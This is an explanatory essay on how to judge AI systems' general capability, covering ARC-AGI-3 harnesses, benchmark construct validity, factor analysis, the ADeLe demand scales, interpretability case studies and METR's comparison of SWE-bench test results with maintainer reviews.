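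Other harnesses do supply the competence. The Foundation released one that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves, and it would be useless on a new game. Many harnesses fall between this one and a harness that only provides memory. Testing them on games their builders have never seen shows where they fall.

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games, and that the ARC Prize Foundation then tried it on the rest. The harness raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. The paper concludes that specially engineered harnesses do not carry over from seen games to unseen ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* presents the first game as familiar and the second as new.

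The evidence is weaker than that. Neither game is among the three that the paper says the researchers worked with, and the second was also hard for people: only 2 of 14 finished it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent by the same Duke team at 50.2% across all 25 public games. Three games could account for at most 12 of those percentage points. If the agent is essentially the harness from the test, much of the harness's benefit transferred to new games, though unevenly.

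Later harnesses did better. By the end of July 2026, three entries on the community leaderboard had self-reported scores of 99% or more on the public games. In two of them, the model had to test its ideas about the rules against the record of the game so far. The builders could study the public games, so the contest, which uses hidden games, offers a stricter comparison. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an openly available model. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses.

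Testing guesses and keeping notes are useful far beyond these games. But Frieder's team chose these methods for ARC-AGI, and Frieder attributes the score to many design choices working together. It may be impossible to divide such a score between the model and its software. Only a test on a different kind of task would show whether the method is general.

According to The Decoder, Chollet argues that a general system should not need people to prepare it for each new task, since ordinary people manage without such help. Competitive programming provides some support for this. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two systems on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Engineers built the first for the contest. It wrote thousands of candidate programs, grouped the ones that behaved alike and chose which to submit, and it scored 213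 points, near the middle of the field. The second, a later general model called o3, scored about 396 without any of these strategies, enough for a gold medal. It had learned to check its own work by writing a slow, simple program and comparing the answers.

The hand-built strategies became unnecessary within about a year. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that good ideas from harnesses will end up inside models in the same way. But o3 also had more training than the earlier model, so the comparison does not show how much the strategies helped. It also does not show that o3 could have managed without human help in a field where it had less practice.

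A buyer can treat competence from a harness as the system's own if the harness comes with the product and works on tasks its builders did not prepare for. If the vendor's engineers have to write new instructions for every new job, the engineers are doing part of the learning.

### Why a full score does not prove AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation regards Astra's results as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and closed. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite goal. Much real work has neither property. An employee asked to improve a postal service's complaints process must decide what "improve" means, and may wait months to find out whether a change has worked. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls Astra impressive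 but says that nobody yet knows how robust its abilities are, and expects many problems with open-ended tasks.

One objection to the whole series is that the Foundation brings out a harder test whenever AI systems solve the last one, so no result could satisfy it. The Foundation replies that the tests measure the gap that remains between AI and people, and have to change as the gap does. It also said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its mind after seeing Astra's result.

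This is a fair defence of making new tests, but part of the objection remains valid. The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. No finite set of games can show that a system meets that definition, although one clear failure can show that it doesn't.

Scores on ARC-AGI-4 may be harder to interpret than scores on the first three versions. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to release it in early 2027 and that its tasks will require new ideas. In the earlier versions, untrained people could do the tasks that systems failed. If most people also fail the new tasks, a low score will no longer show that a system is less general than a person.

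## Reading many test scores as one measure of general capability

A full score on one family of unfamiliar games covers only one kind of task, so companies usually support claims of breadth with scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that Google published results on 19 benchmarks when it released Gemini 3. High scores on many benchmarks are good evidence of breadth only if each benchmark measures the ability it is named for and the benchmarks measure different abilities.

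### Checking what a benchmark measures

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea because nobody can observe an ability such as reasoning directly. Suppose a postal company gives its clerks two reading tests and an arithmetic test. Clerks who do well on one reading test should also do well on the other (convergent validity). The two sets of reading scores should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with the arithmetic scores (discriminant validity). The reading scores should also predict something outside the tests, such as how many addresses a clerk misreads at work (criterion validity). If one reading test correlates more strongly with the arithmetic test than with the other reading test, it may partly measure something else, such as speed at multiple-choice questions.

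Makers of AI benchmarks often skip these checks. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers introducing language model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

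The reviewers also point out that the choice of questions can limit what a score measures. Contestants in the AIME mathematics contest have no calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A high AIME score is therefore weak evidence of skill with awkward numbers.

These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. They also describe only what the papers reported, so a benchmark without published evidence may still be sound.

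### Tests with the same label

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that gave unreliable rankings or no longer separated the models, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. If labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" were informative, two reasoning benchmarks would rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark would.

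Rankings on benchmarks with different capability labels often agreed as closely as rankings on benchmarks with the same label, and summarisation was the only clear exception. Answers to individual questions showed the same pattern. A statistical model with one ability shared by a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark predicted the answers about as well as one with a separate ability for each. A buyer who treats a high reasoning score and a high knowledge score as two pieces of evidence may therefore be counting the same evidence twice.

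A benchmark's format can matter more than its subject to how models rank on it. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), some with multiple-choice questions and others with free answers. A shared format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

Some individual benchmarks also seem to have the wrong label. BBQ is a test of social bias with questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, given only that they often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

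The study does not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Its models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the largest beat the smallest on almost any test. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this overall difference before comparing the labels. Their result is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from a set of scores when the models differ so much in overall strength.

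Criterion validity matters most to a buyer, who wants to know how a system will do on tasks outside the benchmark. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested the criterion validity of four well-known common-sense benchmarks. They ran 23 openly available models on these benchmarks and on eight other tasks that need everyday knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm, understanding indirect requests and tracking someone's false beliefs.

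The benchmark scores helped predict accuracy on only a few of the tasks, and worked best for false beliefs and stories about physical events. For those two, a formula combining commonsense scores with model size and other benchmarks accounted for nearly half of the variation in accuracy among models from families not used to fit it. The formula failed for sarcasm and for emotions in conversation. A model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on another task by an average of six places out of 23.

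Gevers and Daelemans also tried repaired versions of the four benchmarks, in which researchers had removed bad questions or changed the wording. These versions predicted performance on the other tasks no better than the originals did. Improving a benchmark's questions therefore does not guarantee that its scores will predict performance on other tasks.

After the researchers controlled for model size, model family and scores on unrelated benchmarks, no link between a commonsense benchmark and an individual task remained statistically reliable. With only 23 models, and as few as 31 questions in some tasks, they could easily have missed a real link. The study gives good reason to distrust broad claims about common sense, but weaker reason to think that the benchmarks measure nothing beyond a model's overall strength.

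### How one factor can appear

Researchers often use *factor analysis* to look for a common cause behind many scores. It treats each score as a sum:

score = test average + loading × factor + remainder.

The factor is a hidden quantity that varies between models. A test's loading describes how strongly its scores depend on that quantity, and the remainder is the part of the scores that the factor doesn't explain. The method chooses the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between the tests.

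In this invented example, six models of three sizes take four tests:

| Model | Size | Arithmetic | Law | Programming | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 35 | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| B | Small | 25 | 25 | 35 | 35 |
| C | Medium | 55 | 45 | 55 | 45 |
| D | Medium | 45 | 55 | 45 | 55 |
| E | Large | 75 | 65 | 65 | 75 |
| F | Large | 65 | 75 | 75 | 65 |

Every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.886. If a single factor explains the correlations between standardised scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on that factor. A loading of √0.886, or about 0.94, on each test therefore reproduces all the correlations. The factor accounts for 89% of the variance on every test, and an analyst might well call it general ability.

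All the evidence for a common factor in these scores comes from differences in model size. The two models of each size have the same average score (30 for small, 50 for medium and 70 for large), so neither is better overall. Subtracting the average for each size from the scores leaves a correlation of −0.33 between any two tests, so a model that beats the other model of its size at arithmetic tends to do slightly worse than it on the other tests.

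Larger models may score higher across tasks because they have more of some general ability that helps with everything. Or the developers who can afford large models may also pay for more training in arithmetic, law, programming and translation, one by one. Both explanations predict the same table of scores, but only a general ability should also help with a fifth task that no developer has worked on.

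Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls these possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" explanations. It applied principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to real benchmark scores and found that one component accounted for about half of the variation. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations even between benchmarks that rank current models differently.

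A weaker second component distinguished models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, and Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". This is slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. However, the component was only borderline significant.

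Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual benchmark that they cannot have been trained for. The launch of ARC-AGI-3 came fairly close to this. The leading models already did very well on mathematics and programming tests, yet all of them scored below 1% on the new games. This result favours the contingent explanation, although part of the failure came from a harness that discarded the models' reasoning between moves. Scores then rose quickly, which fits either explanation because outsiders do not know what the later models were trained on.

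The ADeLe Team, which has developed a rival method, raises the more basic objection that factor analysis detects only differences between models, so it cannot find an ability that every model has or every model lacks. The factors can therefore change whenever new models appear. One study of language models found three factors, another found one, and Epoch AI found two components.

A combined score is still useful for following progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts many benchmarks on one scale, which lets Epoch AI compare models released so far apart that no single benchmark separates them all. But a high score on the index is only weak evidence that a model can do a job unlike anything in those benchmarks.

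### Success up to a limit

Dhar and colleagues show how success is spread across easy and hard tasks using a measure that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed in 2021. By this measure, a system with limited ability can still be general if it succeeds on nearly every task up to its limit. An evaluator rates each task for difficulty, plots the success rate at each level, and looks at how sharply the curve falls.

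Suppose two systems answer customers' complaints, with equal numbers of complaints in five bands of difficulty:

| Difficulty | 0–1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 100% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| System B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

System A handles almost everything up to a difficulty of about 3 and almost nothing beyond it. System B might handle every complaint about lost parcels, including the hardest, but fail even the simplest ones about customs charges.

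1. *Capability*, Ψ, is the area under the curve. Each band is one unit wide, so Ψ is 3 for both systems.
2. H is the average difficulty of the tasks the system gets right. It is about 1.533 for A and 2.5 for B.
3. *Spread* is S = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ)), and *generality* is 1/S.

For A, the spread is √(3 × 0.067), or about 0.45, and the generality is about 2.2. For B, the spread is √(3 × 2), or about 2.45, and the generality is about 0.4. A system that succeeded on everything up to difficulty 3 and on nothing above it would have H = 1.5, a spread of zero, and infinite generality.

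Systems score higher on this measure when the difficulty of a task predicts whether they will succeed. A manager who can judge how hard a complaint is can use that to decide when to trust System A, but not System B. B could still be the better purchase for a company that can sort its complaints by subject, since it solves the hardest parcel cases, which A does not.

Generality is also meaningless without capability beside it. A system that handled only the easiest fifth of complaints, and handled them perfectly, would have infinite generality too. So would a pocket calculator on a test of nothing but sums. The evaluator still has to choose a wide range of tasks and a fair scale of difficulty, and a scale based on human effort may suit machines badly. (Dhar and colleagues print a different formula for spread. Under their version, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 3 counts as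 less general than one that stops at 1, which defeats the purpose.)

Dhar and colleagues use the measure in a wider argument that evaluators should assess generality and stop talking about intelligence. They distinguish three assumptions behind most intelligence tests for AI: that a good system should do many tasks, that some fixed list of tasks can represent its ability, and that a real inner trait produces its scores. They accept only the first. To show that it does not depend on the others, they imagine engineers who build robots to play sports. If an engineer assumes that handball and badminton are the only sports that matter, the robot fails at polo. Engineers can aim for good performance across all the sports without a fixed list or a theory of "athletic intelligence".

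Models ranked differently on the ARC-AGI puzzles than on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. This difference is weak evidence against intelligence tests, because voters may prefer an answer for its tone or layout.

One objection is that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests that intelligence is real. Dhar and colleagues reply that such correlations can arise because the tasks share some of their demands, so the trait adds nothing to the evaluation. The invented table supports them insofar as it shows that a strong common factor does not prove a common ability. But a buyer still needs to predict performance on untested work, whatever word replaces "intelligence". If a single ability lies behind the scores, high scores on 19 benchmarks are good evidence about a twentieth task; if not, they may be very weak evidence.

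### Matching abilities to demands

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", makes such predictions without assuming that there is only one ability. It extends the idea of plotting success against difficulty from one scale to 18. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, describe the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025).

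Eleven of the scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's beliefs. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to natural science. The other two rate how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", with written descriptions and example questions for every level. A question about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

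The researchers had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Five people rated a sample, and GPT-4o's ratings closely matched their consensus. The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the questions.

To measure one ability, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, and plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand. The model's ability is the level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B's ability for knowledge of natural science was 4.3, and it got 62% of the selected questions right. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would have lowered that score to below 40%, but the ability would have stayed at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not have changed.

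The 18 abilities together form the model's profile. In a simplified case with four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 is given a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. It will probably fail, because the task requires level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. An average score would hide this shortfall.

Profiles also separate abilities that a single index combines. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while logical and quantitative reasoning improved most in models trained to reason at length before answering, including some small ones. These differences suggest that Desai and colleagues' result does not prove that knowledge and reasoning are inseparable.

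The demand ratings can also expose misleading labels. The ADeLe Team found that in 9 of 14 benchmarks, the questions measured none of the abilities the makers said they were testing. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the two demand very different levels of reasoning. Researchers may disagree about whether AI can reason because they are using tests of different difficulty.

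Zhou and colleagues trained a small program for each model to estimate the chance that the model will answer a question correctly. The program uses the question's 18 demand levels and a number for how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers scored it by the chance that it gives a higher estimate to a random question the model got right than to a random one the model got wrong, the same measure used earlier for the X-ray detector.

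| What the program had to predict | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 | Weighted average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 88% | 85% | 84% |
| Tasks left out of its training | 85% | 81% | 81% |
| Whole benchmarks left out of its training | 83% | 71% | 75% |

Microsoft describes the result as about 88% accuracy on new tasks, which is wrong in two ways. The 88% comes from new questions in familiar tasks, and it is a score on a ranking measure, not the share of correct predictions. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time but scored only 50% on the ranking measure. Predicting from a model's average also scores 50%, because it gives every question the same chance of success.

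A program that predicted success from the words in each question averaged 80% on familiar tasks but 48% on unfamiliar benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing. Predictions based on the demand ratings declined much less, and their estimated chances of success had an average error of about four percentage points on unfamiliar benchmarks. A postal company could have its complaints rated on the 18 scales, check the estimated chances of success on a sample, and then send complaints with a low estimated chance to a clerk.

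The method is likely to be less reliable for the newest systems. The drop for o1, the strongest of the 15 models, shows why, as the set contained few questions hard enough to reveal o1's limits. Models have improved greatly since. Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales to level 10 and adding harder questions. Until someone does so and tests current models, the published figures support ADeLe as a method but not any claim about those models.

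A profile can also miss whatever the scales leave out. All the questions were text, and very few required a model to act, see the result and change its plan. The benchmarks left out of training were also sets of short questions, so predicting them successfully does not show that the method can predict performance on a week of office work. If handling a complaint requires searching three databases and waiting for a customer's reply, ratings of the complaint's wording may not capture what makes the task hard.

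## Examining how the system reaches its answers

Two systems with the same test scores may reach their answers in different ways. Philosophers have long argued over whether that difference matters. It can affect how far a buyer should trust a system in cases that nobody has tested.

### A machine with every answer stored

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes an imaginary machine that converses sensibly without thinking. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which one side's replies make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats this for each further sentence. The machine could keep up any one-hour conversation, yet Block argues that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because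 the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is what matters in the example, not its inner processes.

One objection is that nobody could build the table. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a view about what intelligence is.

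This is a good defence of the philosophical argument, but the objection still matters for real products. No developer can store an answer to every case of an open-ended problem, so a system that does well on a fair sample of new cases must be doing more than looking up answers. But it need not be following one general rule. Block suggests that a smaller table combined with conversational tricks might do as well as most people.

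A lookup table containing every correct answer would also be a generalised solution, because the term refers to how much of the task a system covers, not how intelligent it is. A calculator that looked up every sum correctly would be as useful as one that added the numbers.

### What a rule adds to a test score

Evidence of how a system works helps where random sampling is weakest, on very rare failures and cases that nobody can collect yet. There are ten billion pairs of numbers with up to five digits, too many to check by hand. If a program adds column by column and carries correctly, a tester can expect it to succeed on untried pairs. The tester can then concentrate on sums where the rule is hardest to carry out, such as 99,999 + 1, which needs a carry in every column. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) applies this idea to a network that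 adds six-digit numbers. It works out the network's method and proposes reusing the verified parts in larger models, which would then take less effort to check.

### Addition on a clock face

In the best-known case of finding such a rule, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to add on a clock with 113 hours (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). On an ordinary clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. With 113 hours, there are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible pairs of numbers to add, and the network trained on 30% of them.

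The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock:

1. The network turns each number into an angle, at 30° per hour, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. So 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°.
2. It combines these values to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The total here is 420°, which points the same way as 60°.
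3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(60° − 30°c). The score is 1 for c = 2, about 0.87 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8.
4. It chooses the answer with the highest score.

On a clock with 113 hours, neighbouring answers are only 3.2° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network separates them more clearly by adding the scores from five clocks, on which each hour moves the hand 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

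Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by changing the network. Removing the five clocks' contribution reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else slightly improved it. They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in one layer with simple formulas based on the explanation, and accuracy did not change.

Examining the inside of the network also showed that the rule had been forming since about round 1,400 of training. The network got every training pair right early in training, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed low until about round 10,000, then rose to nearly 100% as it lost its memorised answers. For thousands of rounds, a tester with only the scores would have seen no sign of the rule.

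The practical gain was small, because a computer can test all 12,769 pairs in moments. The rule also covers only this one clock. An explanation of one network may not hold for another, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that different training settings produce different circuits for the same task. A recognisable method also doesn't guarantee right answers. The research institute IAIFI describes work that found numbers arranged along a helix inside three language models. One of them, GPT-J, got only 80.5% of two-digit sums right.

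For some small networks, researchers can use an explanation of how the network works to prove a minimum accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 networks trained to pick the largest of several numbers. A better understanding of the mechanism led to proven minimums closer to the networks' actual accuracy. The main obstacle to short proofs was the build-up of small errors with no pattern.

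### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A system can predict accurately without following the rule that generated its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million sequences of planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

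The simulated orbits obeyed Newton's law, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To find out whether the network's predictions depended on this law, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the size of the force. A network that had learned the law should need few examples to do this well. They then used a search program to find the formula that best described the network's answers.

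They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. As a control, they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search found Newton's law all five times.

A light planet's path reveals almost nothing about its mass, which the force depends on, and this could be an objection to the test. However, the researchers had supplied two known forces from each test system, which provide much of the missing information. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again got a nonsensical formula.

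Partial knowledge can still be useful. In the same study, networks trained on the board game Othello almost always predicted legal moves. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, its boards often had pieces wrong but allowed the right set of legal moves. Training on the game also helped with a new task, judging which colour had more pieces on the board. A transformer with that training was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one without it.

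*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with orbits partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training to stop errors from building up.

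They then looked for physical quantities inside the new networks. From a network that could use 100 past positions, they could read off the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). From a network limited to two positions, they could read off the force almost perfectly (about 0.999). The network with the longer history predicted orbits better.

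So a network that lacks Newton's law may still have a rule, in this case Kepler's earlier one that planets move in ellipses. That rule is enough to predict a planet's path around one sun, but not around two suns of similar size, where the paths are no longer simple ellipses. The evidence that the two-position network had learned Newton's law is weaker than it looks because, as Vafa and colleagues point out, a quantity can be readable inside a network without the network using it. Also, all of Liu and colleagues' suns had the same mass, so the force could be calculated from the planet's position alone.

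### Binding sites where nothing can bind

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, called a binding site. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a small molecule attached to it. On a standard benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places about 81% of molecules within 0.2 nanometres of their true position.

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether such predictions depend on the forces that hold a molecule in place. Unlike a rewording test, which keeps the correct answer the same, theirs changed the binding site so much that the answer should change. They replaced 11 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the site where the protein CDK2 holds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They gave each version to AlphaFold 3 and three other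 predictors, and ran physical simulations to estimate whether ATP would stay in the site.

| Change to the site | Predictions | ATP bound in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four put ATP in the site | 61% |
| Smallest amino acid throughout | All four kept ATP in much the same position | 42% |
| Bulky amino acids throughout | Two kept ATP fully inside, and the others moved it but stayed close | 0% |
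| Amino acids with opposite properties | All four still put ATP in the site | 0% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence, because the simulations show that ATP could still bind after the mildest change. Some predicted structures had overlapping atoms. Three of the four predictors also kept a molecule near its usual position in altered versions of MEK1, a protein not in their training data.

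Masters and colleagues then made the same three changes to 285 protein complexes and tested AlphaFold 3 on them. Among its high-confidence predictions, 78% had the molecule in the right position when the site was intact, and between 42% and 52% still had it there after the changes, so the damage affected some predictions but not many others. The share of wrong predictions is uncertain because the reported simulations do not cover these complexes. The researchers suggest that the predictions likely stayed the same because the predictors use data on related proteins, and a search for relatives probably returns the same ones after a few amino acids change.

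Other studies give a mixed picture. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* describes how, in tests on known complexes, protein models from the earlier AlphaFold 2 seemed to give less accurate positions for small molecules than experimental structures did. Yet when researchers searched for new binding molecules, the models and the experimental structures led to similar numbers of them, of similar quality. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* found that predictors could place a drug correctly but still get the shape of the binding site wrong. For one protein, most predictors missed an arrangement that no published structure had shown before 2025. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* reports that another predictor, Boltz-2, was better at identifying binding molecules when they resembled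 those in its training data.

These results are compatible, because a predictor can be useful in the search for new drugs and still be unreliable at predicting whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding. A chemist who studies drug resistance has to predict the effects of mutations, and ordinary benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well a system does that.

Buyers can run this kind of test without seeing inside a system. For example, a postal service could print the same address with several different postcodes. If the address-reading machine keeps returning the town's real postcode, it is using the town's name instead of reading the digits.

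### Large models and rules of thumb

Researchers can explain only a little of what large models do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and also a more direct association between Dallas and Austin. When they replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence of two-step reasoning in that example, but the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

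Most detailed analyses still concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that most current methods explain how a model chooses a single token (a word or part of one), so they do not explain how it carries out a task that takes hours. A model's own account, such as GPT-6 Astra's written notes on the rules of a game, is easier to obtain but may not match the computation behind its moves.

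It would also be unfair to demand one universal rule from a machine when people often solve problems without one. For example, astronomers used Kepler's ellipses to predict orbits accurately long before Newton explained them. Block accepts that human thought may rely on methods that work on real problems only because those problems are short enough.

Several simple methods can be enough if together they cover the whole problem. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one route estimates the total at about 92 while another computes the last digit, 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. This combination works whenever the last digit is right and the estimate is less than 5 away from the true total. A tester who knows this can look for sums where the estimate is poor, which is likely to reveal failures sooner than trying sums at random.

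## Measuring success at the real job

Finding out whether a system is useful to the people who depend on it takes a field test, which measures the system on real work or a close imitation of it. Knowing where the system's method is weak helps a tester find its mistakes, but does not show whether it is useful.

Suppose a postal company tests a system that drafts replies to complaints. An automated check finds the right parcel number and refund in 80% of the drafts. Supervisors would send 55% of the drafts without changes. Clerks who start from a draft answer 20% more letters a day. The share of customers who write in again stays the same. All of these results could come from the same month, and a vendor could truthfully quote any of them.

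The results differ partly because they were judged in different ways. A program checks only what someone specified, while a supervisor also notices a rude tone but may disagree with other supervisors. The results also depend on whether people work with the system, because a careful clerk can fix a bad draft that a hurried one might send. The figure of 55% means little without a comparison, such as the share of the clerks' own letters that supervisors would send unchanged. The company also has to choose which outcome to measure. It cares more about satisfied customers than finished letters, but satisfaction also depends on late vans and lost parcels, so it is a less direct measure of the system.

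### Would the maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of Python repairs, uses automatic tests to judge whether a repair succeeds. In real projects, a maintainer, one of the programmers who look after the code, reads each proposed change and either accepts it or asks for revisions. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how closely maintainers' decisions match the test results.

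METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest from late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. That had happened on only one of the 27 tasks involved, so in its main analysis METR assumed that a maintainer would reject any change that failed the tests.

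The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They reviewed the code much as they normally would, but without the project's usual automatic checks. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models because a real project would often require tests.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, and their standards change over the years. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

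adjusted rate = model's acceptance rate ÷ 68%.

If the maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of tasks and human-written changes on 68%, the model's adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. An adjusted rate of 100% would mean that the maintainers accepted the model's changes as often as the human-written ones.

On average, the models' scores on the automatic tests were about 24 percentage points above their acceptance rates after adjusting for inconsistent reviewers, and about 35 points above the unadjusted rates. Both gaps are consistent with models that passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and won acceptance on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. On those figures, a little under half of the changes that passed the tests would fail review even after the adjustment. METR summarises this as "roughly half".

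The adjustment is fair if maintainers wrongly reject good changes from models and from people equally often. The human rate of 68% comes from only 47 reviews, so by the formula for the margin of an error rate, it is uncertain by about 14 points either way. METR's published margins leave this uncertainty out. The average gap would be about 30 points if the human rate were 82%, and about 16 if it were 54%. The gap is therefore real, but 24 points is only a rough estimate of its size.

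Some rejections concerned only style or the project's conventions. In others, the change passed the tests but broke other code or did not fix the reported problem. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human-written changes met this standard, but the models scored only about half as high as on the automatic tests. Strict reviewing therefore cannot explain most of the gap.

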